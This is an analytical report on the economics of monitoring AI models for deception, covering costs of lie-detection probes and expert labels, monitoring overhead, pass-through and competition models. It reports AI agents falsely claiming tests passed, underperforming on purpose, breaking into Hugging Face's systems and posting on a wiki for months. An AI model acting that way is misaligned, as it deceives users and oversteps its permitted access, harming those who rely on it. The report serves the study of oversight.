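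Training the probe on the model's own answers largely solved the problem for a 70-billion-parameter model. To obtain lies, the researchers often instructed the model to deceive, then used a language model to check the results. This produced a verified pair of truthful and deceptive answers for about 90% of prompts, without experts having to search for lies. But a probe trained on requested lies may miss other kinds, as Cooney and colleagues found with lies that models had learned in training.

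### What the labels would cost

Suppose a developer has 100,000 responses to label, 10% of them deceptive. For illustration, assume a cheap label costs $1 and an expert label costs $30. The developer buys 5,000 expert labels to train a probe that catches 99% of lies.

| Item | 5% false positive rate | 50% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels to train the probe | $150,000 | $150,000 |
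| Expert labels for 9,900 flagged lies | $297,000 | $297,000 |
| Expert labels for flagged truthful responses | $135,000 | $1,350,000 |
| Cheap labels for everything else | $85,600 | $45,100 |
| Total | $667,600 | $1,842,100 |

Expert labels for all 100,000 responses would cost $3 million, so SOLiD saves money in both cases. Each extra percentage point of false positives sends 900 more truthful responses to experts and adds $26,100. The 5% rate would require a better probe than the one in the 2025 study, whose false positive rate was above 10% when it caught this many lies. At 10%, the total would be $798,100.

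At the 5% rate, cheap labels account for only 13% of the total cost, so replacing the cheap labellers with a language model would save less money than halving the number of expert labels needed to train and support the probe.

SOLiD-Defer would cost $235,600 at the 5% false-positive rate and $195,100 at the 50% rate. The cost falls as the probe gets worse because the developer doesn't pay anyone to review flagged responses. A developer watching only its labelling budget would miss that it was penalising 45,000 truthful answers instead of 4,500.

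Another alternative is to have experts judge a random 38% of responses and cheap labellers judge the rest. This would cost about $1.2 million, and lies would win about half of their comparisons. SOLiD costs more than that once the false positive rate passes about 25%, but it deters lying much more strongly, since a lie wins only about one comparison in eight when the probe catches 99% of lies. However, a model can't learn to avoid random checks by changing its wording.

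Rare lies make the probe itself expensive. If f is the share of responses that are lies, n the number of lies needed to train the probe and N the number of responses to label, Cundy and Gleave calculate the number of expert labels as

n / f + N(f TPR + (1 − f) FPR)

In the example, experts label 5,000 responses and find about 500 lies. If only 1% of responses were deceptive, they would have to read 50,000 to find as many, which would cost $1.5 million before the probe screened anything.

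A less accurate probe can therefore be cheaper. Cundy and Gleave consider a case with 120,000 responses, 10% of them lies, and a probe that catches 80% of the lies. Training the probe on 3,000 lies gives a false positive rate of 1% and requires 40,680 expert labels in total. Training it on 300 raises the false positive rate to 5% but reduces the total to 18,000 labels, because experts review far fewer responses to find training examples.

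### Pay and prices in 2026

The market price of an expert label depends on the expert's field and how long the judgement takes. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers.

Most AI training work pays less. The median advertised rate in early December was $50 an hour, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), which lists openings at many firms. Testing models' safety is probably closer to spotting lies, and AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* puts the median for that work at $90 an hour for jobs open to US residents. Medians at individual firms ranged from $50 to $150.

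Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, reports that the labelling firm Surge AI advertised rates of $25 to $50 an hour for general work in August, and $75 to $150 for specialists. It says most competitors use workers in poorer countries who earn about $5 an hour.

Developers pay more than these rates, because the labelling firm takes a share. The clearest figures are for Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers. It paid an average of $85 an hour in October 2025, according to Contrary Research's profile of the company. About two thirds of its revenue goes to its contractors, according to a Chinese report on its financial documents (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). Its gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

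If workers receive two thirds of the price, the developer pays $1.50 for every dollar of their wages. The table shows how much of the workers' time the price of the example's labels would buy at that markup.

| Worker | Hourly pay | Price to the developer | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | $400 | $600 | 3 minutes for $30 |
| Safety tester | $90 | $135 | 13 minutes for $30 |
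| Generalist at Surge's lower rate | $25 | $37.50 | 96 seconds for $1 |
| Worker at $5 an hour | $5 | $7.50 | 8 minutes for $1 |

Thirteen minutes is plenty for a short DolusChat conversation, but a lawyer may need more than three minutes to check one legal citation. If each judgement took a lawyer 15 minutes, an expert label would cost $150. SOLiD at the 5% false positive rate would then cost about $3 million, and using experts for every label would cost $15 million. Surge's prices may be even higher, since Contrary Research reports that it charges at least 50% more than its competitors.

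These firms have grown quickly. Mercor took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products (Weinberg and Hornstein, *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). If two thirds of that revenue went to contractors, they received about $410 million. Sacra's company profile *Mercor* estimates that gross revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October. Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, was earning nearly $1 billion a year from AI training when Weinberg and Hornstein reported on it, up from $550 million in January.

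These revenues cover every kind of training data, and the reports don't give a separate figure for honesty labels. The $667,600 in the example is about 0.1% of Mercor's revenue for half a year, so one round of honesty labelling would be a small purchase for a large developer. But repeating the labelling in 50 professional fields, to give each a matching probe, would cost about $33 million at the example's prices. A new model would need at least a new probe.

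By one estimate, data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing for final training runs. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, compared the estimated 2024 revenue of several labelling firms with the reported training costs of leading models released that year. The comparison left out failed runs, earlier research and the cost of building data centres, and it is too old to use for a 2026 budget.

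### Training models to report their own misconduct

A developer could also train a model to admit when it has misled someone. After each task, the model would write a separate report on its own conduct, and the developer would reward the report only for accuracy. Admitting a false claim would therefore not lower the reward for the task.

Writing the reports should be cheap. If a training session costs 25 cents in inference and the report adds 10%, 100,000 reports cost $2,500. Checking them costs much more, because someone has to find out what the model did. Expert checks at $30 each would cost $3 million. An automated reviewer at 60 cents per report, the price of the benchmark audits described earlier, would cost $60,000.

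The automated reviewer has the same problem as cheap labels. Whenever it misses a lie, it rewards the model for reporting that nothing went wrong. Rewarding every admission would not solve this, because the model could learn to confess to things it had not done. Each false confession might also take up a reviewer's time.

Developers can reduce the cost by training on tasks with a known outcome, such as a coding task whose log shows whether the tests passed. A simple program can check the model's report on such a task for almost nothing. It can't detect deliberate underperformance or a selective summary, so the developer would still need experts for those cases, or would have to hope that honesty learned on the easy ones carries over.

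## Who bears the cost along the supply chain

Developers pay for labels, monitors and reviewers, but they may recover some of the money by charging customers more. Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that a seller adds to its price. A developer that spends 5 cents more per session and raises its price by 2 cents has passed through 40%, and the other 3 cents come out of its profit.

### How much of a cost reaches the buyer

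In a competitive market, pass-through depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react to price. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers' output rises. Suppose every seller's cost goes up by a small amount t per session. Buyers pay p, sellers keep p − t, and demand equals supply when D(p) = S(p − t). Differentiating both sides with respect to t gives

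pass-through = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

with both elasticities taken as absolute values. If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1, buyers bear three quarters of the cost. If the two are the other way round, buyers bear a quarter.

A monopolist with a constant cost per session and a straight demand line passes on exactly half of a cost increase to its customers. Suppose nobody would buy a session at $1 and demand grows steadily as the price falls. The monopolist's most profitable price is then (1 + c)/2, where c is its cost per session in dollars. If monitoring raises c from 25 to 30 cents, the price rises from 62.5 to 65 cents. The monopolist also loses some sales, and its total loss is twice that of its customers.

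The one-half result assumes a straight-line demand curve. With a constant demand elasticity of 3, a monopolist charges 1.5 times its marginal cost, so monitoring that adds 5 cents to that cost raises the price by 7.5 cents.

The market for leading models fits neither case well, since a few large firms sell products that differ but often substitute for one another. The share of a monitor's cost that reaches customers depends heavily on how many of these firms incur it. The competitive formula assumes that every seller does. If only one developer adds a monitor, competition limits how much it can raise its price, so it absorbs most of the expense. Customers might therefore pay almost none of the cost of a monitor that one developer adopts voluntarily, but most of the cost if a regulator requires every developer to use it.

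When processors are scarce, sellers cannot expand output, so the supply elasticity is near zero and a tax on each session would fall almost entirely on sellers. But monitoring uses up the scarce processors. If every developer added a 20% overhead, the same hardware would serve about 17% fewer sessions. With a constant demand elasticity of 2, the price would have to rise by nearly 10% to bring demand down that far.

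### OpenAI's promise to its customers

According to an August report in The Next Web, a spokesperson told The Register, a technology news site, that OpenAI's 20% overhead reflects internal research and that the company will not pass the cost on to customers.

If the cost does come from research, the promise is plausible. Monitoring a training run costs the same whether OpenAI later sells a million sessions or a billion. In standard theory, a firm sets its price based on what one more session costs and what customers will pay, so a fixed cost gives it no immediate reason to charge more. But over several years, revenue has to cover research too, or investors will stop funding it.

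The cost of monitoring customers' sessions grows with sales, and a promise about internal research doesn't clearly cover OpenAI's monitoring of outside use.

Customers would struggle to check OpenAI's promise in any case, because they would need to know what the company would have charged without the monitors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. When prices are falling, a developer can pass on a cost by cutting its price by, say, 7% instead of 10%. It could also tighten usage limits or serve customers more slowly.

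### What the overhead takes out of revenue

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that the overhead will inevitably squeeze margins, whatever OpenAI charges. A developer that absorbs the whole cost loses a share of its revenue equal to

overhead × (1 − compute margin)

The compute margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the servers that paying users use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins*, OpenAI's compute margin reached about 70% in October 2025, and Anthropic expected 53% by the end of that year. At a 70% margin, servers take 30% of revenue, so monitoring that adds 20% to the cost of all paid inference would lower the margin by 6 percentage points. The same monitoring would lower a 53% margin by 9.4 points.

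More recent figures measure different things. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion and a cost of revenue, mainly inference, of $3.5 billion, according to 龙's Chinese news report *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. The research firm SemiAnalysis derived an inference gross margin of 85% for Anthropic from the company's October share prospectus, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. Sacra's broader measure puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.72 times its total spending on compute and infrastructure.

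| Developer and period | Costs counted | Margin | Points of revenue taken by a 20% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Servers for paying users | 70% | 6 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 (expected) | Servers for paying users | 53% | 9.4 |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | All cost of revenue | 39% | About 12 |
| Anthropic, October 2026 prospectus | Inference, as SemiAnalysis measures it | 85% | 3 |
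| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | All compute and infrastructure | 42% | 11.6 |

The last row is a ceiling, because it applies the overhead to training and other compute that an inference monitor would not read.

The gap between the 70% and 39% margins given for OpenAI half a year apart seems to come mostly from people who use ChatGPT for free, and probably doesn't reflect a real fall. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that free users took 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference compute in 2025. That year the company spent around $4.5 billion on serving paying users and $8.8 billion on running all its models, against revenue of $13.1 billion. A 20% monitoring overhead would have cost $0.9 billion, or 6.9% of revenue, if applied only to paying users, and about $1.8 billion, or 13.4%, if applied to all use. OpenAI can't raise the price of a free session,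 so paying customers, advertisers or investors would have to cover the cost of monitoring it.

At an 85% margin, the same overhead would have cost Anthropic about $510 million of its $17 billion third-quarter revenue, nearly as much as its price cuts and discounts did. But Anthropic has not published an overall monitoring overhead. If it were the roughly 1% that Anthropic reported for its weapons classifier, the cost would be about $26 million.

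Monitoring overhead is easier to afford when each unit of compute earns more. According to the economist DeLong, SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's inference margin rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year. Even with no improvement in the monitor, a 20% overhead on inference costs would fall from 12.4% of revenue at a 38% margin to 6% at a 70% margin.

Average margins may still understate the cost of adding a monitor today. Anthropic told investors that compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, and it used about $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter. If the monitors had to run on processors that cost twice the average, they would use 6% of revenue instead of 3%.

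### Investors, hosts and customers

Shareholders, including employees who hold stock, pay any monitoring costs that a developer absorbs. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against $13 billion in revenue, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. The figures come from audited accounts that Zitron (2026) published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. When a company loses this much money, its investors pay for its monitors along with much of its other research.

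Cloud hosts can gain, because they rent out the extra processors. Microsoft may also take part of any price increase by OpenAI. Sevilla and colleagues wrote in January that OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, a rate neither company had confirmed. At that rate, OpenAI would have to raise prices by 7.5% to cover a cost equal to 6% of its revenue, even if no customer left.

Anthropic would probably find it hard to pass on a cost that its rivals didn't share. Its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), so demand for its models in particular may be quite elastic. Its supply is less flexible, because it cannot cancel 70% of its $630 billion in infrastructure contracts (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). In the competitive formula, elastic demand and inelastic supply both lower pass-through.

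Demand for AI as a whole looks much less elastic. 许 reports that Anthropic's customers among the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, spend on average less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it. A 6% price rise would add less than 0.006% to such a company's costs. The company might switch suppliers over that, but it would hardly stop using AI if every supplier charged 6% more.

Small customers may bear more of a price increase than large ones. Sacra reports that 74% of Anthropic's revenue came from 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over the preceding year. They paid about $2.2 million each on average, enough to bargain for a discount or a fixed price. The other 40 million or so customers paid about $230 each and presumably paid the listed price.

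### What a deployer can buy

A deployer can add its own monitor to a model it buys, and the compute is cheap. One option is gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. It classifies text according to a policy the customer writes. AI Model Matrix, a price-comparison site, lists it at 7.5 cents per million tokens read and 30 cents per million written. At those prices, reading a 100,000-token session and writing a 1,000-token verdict would cost about 0.78 cents, or $7,800 for a million sessions.

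In the earlier example, by contrast, human review of the sessions flagged at a 2% false positive rate cost $513,700. One more percentage point of false positives would add about $250,000, or 32 times the price of the guardrail. The false positive rate should therefore matter much more than the price per token to a deployer comparing guardrails.

The model can also read only about 131,000 tokens at once. A deployer has to split longer sessions, which may separate the log of a failed test from the claim that the test passed.

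Most ready-made content-safety services screen for hate, violence, sexual material, self-harm, personal data or attempted jailbreaks, but not for deception. A false report of finished work contains none of the things they screen for. Groundedness checks, which Amazon and Microsoft have offered, come closest to detecting deception. They compare an answer with a source text and flag claims the source does not support. They were designed for answers based on documents, but a deployer could supply an agent's tool log as the source. The check would still not distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, and it would miss a claim about anything the log left out.

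### Closed and open models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and gives customers only text through an API, so they have no activations to probe. A deployer can replay its sessions through an open model and probe that one, as in *AgentDecept*, but the second model's activations may not show what the first one represented. Developers also tend to show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly because a rival could train its own model on the full text. A deployer can therefore compare an agent's claims with its actions, but often can't check whether the model internally represented a claim as false.

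With an open-weight model, the deployer can run probes, keep the full chain of thought and choose its own thresholds. It also has to pay for what the developer of a closed model would provide. In the earlier labelling example, the 5,000 expert labels used to train a probe cost $150,000. For a deployer with 100,000 sessions a year, that is $1.50 per session, six times the 25 cents assumed earlier for inference. A developer that spread the same labels over a billion sessions would pay 0.015 cents per session.

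Small deployers could share the expense if someone published a tested probe for a popular open model. Each would still have to check the probe on its own traffic, and any that retrained the model might need a new probe. A closed model will probably be cheaper for most small firms to oversee if its developer looks for the lies that matter to them, though they have little way to find out whether it does.

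### Contracts and outside evaluators

Standard contracts for commercial AI services have given deployers little help in recovering the cost of a model's lie that the developer missed. They typically cap the developer's liability at around what the deployer paid in the previous 12 months. Their indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses, have mainly dealt with claims that a model's output infringed a copyright. Such an indemnity would not cover losses from a model's false report that an invoice was paid.

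If liability is capped at one year's fees, an average large Anthropic customer could recover at most about $2.2 million and an average small one about $230, however large the loss. Courts may not enforce every cap, but a customer who has to sue to find out must also pay legal costs.

Limited liability also affects how much monitoring a developer will buy. Suppose a missed lie costs a deployer $5,000 and the developer refunds only the 25-cent session. In the earlier example, raising the false positive rate from 2% to 5% caught additional lies at $1,759 each, so the two firms together would save $3,241 for each additional lie caught. But the developer would lose money on the stricter setting unless the deployer paid for it or threatened to leave.

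Audit rights would let a deployer check what it is paying for, but the audit clauses in cloud contracts usually cover security and the handling of personal data. To check how well the developer monitors for deception, a deployer would need other records, such as the share of its sessions that are monitored, the share of planted lies that are detected, and how long flags take to review. Only the largest deployers are likely to have the bargaining power to get these records.

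Most deployers therefore depend on outside evaluators. Taxpayers fund AISI. METR relies mainly on donations and says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits from them. Developers also bring in commercial firms. The Next Web reports that the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI review the Hugging Face breach.

Whoever pays an evaluator can influence what it studies and publishes, even without asking for a favourable result. Epoch AI, the research institute that published the profitability analysis by Sevilla and colleagues, discloses commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic and states that neither company reviewed the work. Readers can take such a disclosure into account, but it doesn't remove the financial dependence.

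The evaluators' labour is a small expense. At $500,000 a year each, the two evaluators who spent three weeks inside OpenAI would have cost about $58,000. Access is harder to get than money, because an evaluator can't buy access to the internal logs if the developer refuses it.

### Costs that appear on no invoice

Users spend their own time on oversight. If a person costs $50 an hour and spends three minutes checking each report from an agent, checking a million reports costs $2.5 million, nearly five times the cost of central human review at the 2% setting. A monitor good enough to let users safely skip half their checks would save them $1.25 million, but the developer would see none of that money unless it could charge for the improvement.

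Delay usually costs less. If a cascade holds 5.5% of sessions for 20 seconds, users wait about 306 hours in total per million sessions, which is worth $15,300 at the same wage. This assumes people sit idle while they wait. The cost would be far higher if the delay stopped an urgent repair.

When monitoring wrongly blocks users' work, it can shift a cost from the developer to those users without reducing it much. In the earlier example, an automated reviewer wrongly flagged about 7,800 honest sessions, and removing the people who checked its decisions saved the developer about $209,000. If each rejection wasted half an hour of a user's time, users would lose time worth $195,000. The developer would report a large saving, but developer and users together would be only about $14,000 better off.

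Outsiders bear costs even though they chose neither the model nor its monitors. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, although Hugging Face was not testing them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents spent two months posting on a German wiki. Neither case is mainly about deception, and the agents in the Hugging Face breach declined to trick people into helping them. But both show how long or how far an agent can go before the people affected have any say.

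No one has reliably estimated the total cost to outsiders of lies that monitoring misses. Someone harmed by a false medical summary or a fabricated reference may never learn that a model wrote it, and so may never report the loss.

### What each party pays, sees and can change

| Party | What it pays | What it can observe | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling firms and workers | Time, when a hard case takes longer than the rate allows | The answers they judge, often without the model's logs | How carefully they check |
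| Developers | Labels, monitoring compute, staff and delayed research | Activations, full reasoning and all monitored traffic | Training, coverage, thresholds and release dates |
| Developers' investors | Costs that customers don't cover | Company accounts, which rarely list oversight separately | Funding and, for some, board votes |
| Cloud hosts | Little, since they earn rent on the extra compute | Processor use, but usually not the content of sessions | The price and supply of compute |
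| Deployers of closed models | Any price rise, their own guardrails and reviewers, and losses above the liability cap | Outputs, tool actions and sometimes a summary of the reasoning | The supplier, the agent's permissions and checks before acting |
| Deployers of open-weight models | Everything from processors to expert labels | Activations and full reasoning | The model, its probes and their thresholds |
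| End users | Checking time, delays, repeated work and losses from missed lies | The answer and whatever records the product shows | How far they rely on the answer |
| Outside evaluators and their funders | Staff and computing | Whatever the developer lets them see | What they test and, where their agreements allow, what they publish |
| Outsiders | Harm from lies and misconduct that nobody stopped | Usually nothing until after the harm | Very little beforehand; afterwards they can complain or sue |

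## Economic theory on when competition reduces oversight

Users and outsiders bear much of the harm from lies that monitoring misses, so a developer has reason to spend too little on oversight even if it has no competitors. Competition makes this worse in some economic models but not in others.

### Two developers

Suppose two developers split a market worth V a year in profit. Each can keep its oversight or cut it. Cutting saves c. A developer that cuts alone also wins a share s of the market's profit from its rival, because it can release models sooner or sell them more cheaply. But cutting raises the chance of a serious incident by d, and an incident costs the developer L. Cutting pays when

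c + sV > dL

The condition is the same whatever the rival does, because cutting oversight gains a firm sV if the rival keeps its oversight and prevents a loss of sV if the rival has already cut.

Suppose V is $10 billion, c is $200 million, s is 3%, d is 2 percentage points and L is $15 billion. Cutting monitoring then brings in $500 million and costs $300 million in expected losses. The table shows one developer's expected annual profit in millions of dollars.

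| | Rival keeps oversight | Rival cuts oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps oversight | 4,800 | 4,500 |
| Developer cuts oversight | 5,000 | 4,700 |

Both developers cut and earn $4.7 billion each, although each would earn $4.8 billion if neither did.

If cutting wins only 0.5% of the market, it brings in $250 million, less than the $300 million it costs, so neither developer cuts.

Competition changes the decision only when dL is between c and c + sV. If dL is below c, a developer would cut oversight even without rivals. In the first example, competition causes the cut only if an incident would cost the developer between $10 billion and $25 billion.

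The share s can also be negative, if customers leave a developer that cuts oversight. Suppose s is −1% and L is $7.5 billion. A monopolist would cut oversight, because it would save $200 million and add $150 million in expected losses. A developer with a rival would also lose $100 million in business, so it would keep its oversight. Much of the disagreement about competition is about whether s is positive or negative.

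Developers also compete year after year, which gives them a reason not to cut oversight. Suppose each keeps its oversight until it discovers that the other has cut, then cuts its own permanently. In the first example, a developer that cuts secretly gains $200 million a year until its rival finds out and loses $100 million a year afterwards. If it values each year's profit at 80% of the previous year's, cutting leaves it worse off if discovery takes one year but better off if discovery takes two.

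### Races with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams.

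When no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses

safety = µ / (en)

up to a maximum of 1. Giving up a little safety improves a team's chance of winning, while the added risk matters only if the team wins. With more teams, each wins less often and has less reason to be careful. The table applies the formulas to µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
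|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams does not always increase the risk. If µ is 10 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%. The risk falls because only weak teams give up safety in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

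The result on information depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. With k as a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

exp(m k1) / (exp(m k1) + exp(m k2))

A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 99% chance if m is 50. In this model, the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless small leads are very likely to decide it. Neither model covers information about oversight, so neither is an argument against publishing how well a developer's monitors work.

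Unlike these races, the competition to sell AI agents doesn't end with a false report of a passed test, and a developer in second place still has customers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster affects every firm equally. But when an agent lies to a customer, its developer may lose that customer to a rival, which gives the developer a stronger reason to be careful than in their race model.

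The danger is also greater because any developer's AI system can deceive someone, whereas only the winner can cause a disaster in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter, because everyone benefits from each competitor's precautions and each therefore leaves more of them to the others.

It is also unclear how a developer behaves when it falls behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competing states and finds that a state behind a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players acted less safely when they fell behind. If companies behave like those players, oversight is most at risk at a developer that has just lost its lead.

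### Shared risk and cooperation

An incident at one developer can hurt the others, for example by turning customers against AI agents in general. In the two-developer model, if an incident costs each developer L, a developer that cuts monitoring considers only its own loss of dL, although the two together lose 2dL.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the effect of the shared hazard from that of the contest for customers. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumed this figure and set the strength of the contest to match it. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months. In the main scenario, the contest explains more of the extra risk than the shared hazard does.

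Gan holds each lab's safety effort at 5% of its compute, so the model cannot show whether competition reduces oversight. Its results suggest that more safety work is a weak substitute for slowing down. Raising the safety share to 25% at every lab reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while the common rule reduces it to 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

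Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that two competing firms might slow down without any rule requiring it. In their model, each firm earns more as it advances, but whenever the leader is ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms race when this risk is low and can either race or hold back when it is intermediate. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not.

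Suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year and that safety advances half as fast as the firms can. By the paper's formula, both firms do better by keeping pace with safety if racing carries an effective disaster risk above 10% a year. A single lie to a customer is far less serious than such a disaster, so this kind of restraint gives little protection against ordinary deception. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, for the same reason that slow discovery makes secret cuts more attractive in the two-developer example.

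According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a developer is more likely to cooperate if it trusts its rivals to do the same, gains more when everyone cooperates, loses less if it cooperates alone, gains less by cheating, and loses more if everyone cheats. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

Trust would not stop developers from cutting oversight in the first two-developer example, because each earns $200 million more by cutting whether or not its rival does. Trust matters when repeated competition or some other penalty makes cooperation the best response to a cooperative rival. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage to being first, but acknowledge that companies entering a market later often do better. Without that advantage, s would be smaller and developers would have less reason to cut oversight.

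### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

Better monitors should make oversight cheaper, but developers may respond by taking more risk. Modeling Cooperation, a group that studies AI competition, built a web tool based on a model by Trager and colleagues. In the model, a safety breakthrough lets developers reach the same performance with less risk, but competition can push them to build more capable and riskier systems until the whole safety benefit is gone.

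Safety research remains beneficial if developers are already near the highest performance they can afford. It may therefore help most when developers care least about safety, because they have already pushed performance about as far as they can. In the model, a safety breakthrough can also raise total risk, but only under assumptions the group considers unlikely to hold in practice.

A developer may take more risk even without a rival, as the essay *Notes on risk compensation* explains. Let C be capability and S safety work, and suppose that the chance of avoiding disaster is exp(−C/S). If the developer's benefit is proportional to C and it gets nothing after a disaster, it maximises

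C exp(−C/S)

The developer's best choice is C = S, which gives a 37% chance of avoiding disaster at any level of safety work, because doubling S leads the developer to double C. But if C cannot go above 10, raising S to 20 increases the chance to 61%.

For an agent, C could be the hours it works between human checks. If a better monitor halves the lies missed per hour and the developer doubles the hours, the monitor still misses the same number of lies between checks. Users do benefit, because they get twice as much work between checks. The offset is limited when a job takes only a few hours, because the developer can't keep adding hours.

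Cheaper computing can have a similar effect. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume that

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

and that performance is proportional to performance compute raised to the power β. A higher θ means that safety becomes harder to achieve as performance improves. When competitors are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β.

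If α and β are both 0.5, doubling both kinds of compute multiplies safety by 0.84 when θ is 1.5 and by 1.19 when θ is 0.5. Chain-of-thought monitorability has fallen in some newer models, which suggests that θ may be positive for honesty oversight, but nobody has measured θ for this kind of oversight. Jensen and colleagues note that θ may be low, or even negative, where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars. A market can work this way only if buyers can tell which products are safe.

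### What buyers can't see

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, explains how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. Suppose a careful AI developer spends 30 cents on a session, including 5 cents for monitoring, and a careless one spends 25 cents. A careful session is worth 32 cents to a buyer and a careless one 26 cents, so the careful product creates more value after costs. If half of developers are careful and buyers can't tell which, they will pay only the average value of 29 cents. The careful developer loses a cent on every session and must cut its monitoring or leave the market.

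At this cost, careful developers can stay in business only if they supply at least two thirds of sessions. Even then, each could save 5 cents by secretly cutting its monitoring. Sellers in Akerlof's example mostly don't choose whether their car is good or bad, but a developer chooses its level of oversight with every release, so it faces this temptation each time.

Deception can be even harder for buyers to detect than defects in a used car. Economists distinguish experience goods, whose quality buyers learn by using them, from credence goods, whose quality buyers may not know even afterwards. Car repair is a standard example of a credence good, since the mechanic who diagnoses the fault also sells the repair. A client may find out the next day that an AI agent falsely claimed a program works, but may never discover that an agent skipped half the files in a legal review.

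When a developer monitors its own model and reports few lies, customers can't tell whether the model is honest or the monitor misses a lot. Economic theory predicts that sellers will spend too little on quality that buyers can neither verify nor get compensation for, so the shortfall should be largest in monitoring for undiscovered lies.

Askell and colleagues add that developers may misjudge the risk of their own systems. Suppose that cutting oversight raises the chance of an incident by 4 percentage points, but the developer thinks the increase is 2 points. If an incident costs $15 billion, the developer expects cutting oversight to add $300 million in expected losses, when the correct figure is $600 million. In the first example, this mistake alone would lead it to cut oversight that was worth keeping.

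### How competition can increase oversight

The strongest commercial argument for oversight is the time it could save customers. In the earlier illustration, monitoring that let users safely skip half their checks saved them $1.25 per report, 25 times the assumed compute cost of 5 cents. A developer that could prove such savings to its customers could win business or charge more.

Large business buyers could ask for that proof. A $50,000 test with planted lies would add only about 2% to what a large Anthropic customer spends in an average year, but small customers could not afford one. Few buyers would need to act on the results. In the two-developer example, a developer that cut oversight would lose its $200 million saving if customers accounting for 2% of the market's profit left. Small customers would benefit too, unless the developer monitored only its large accounts more carefully.

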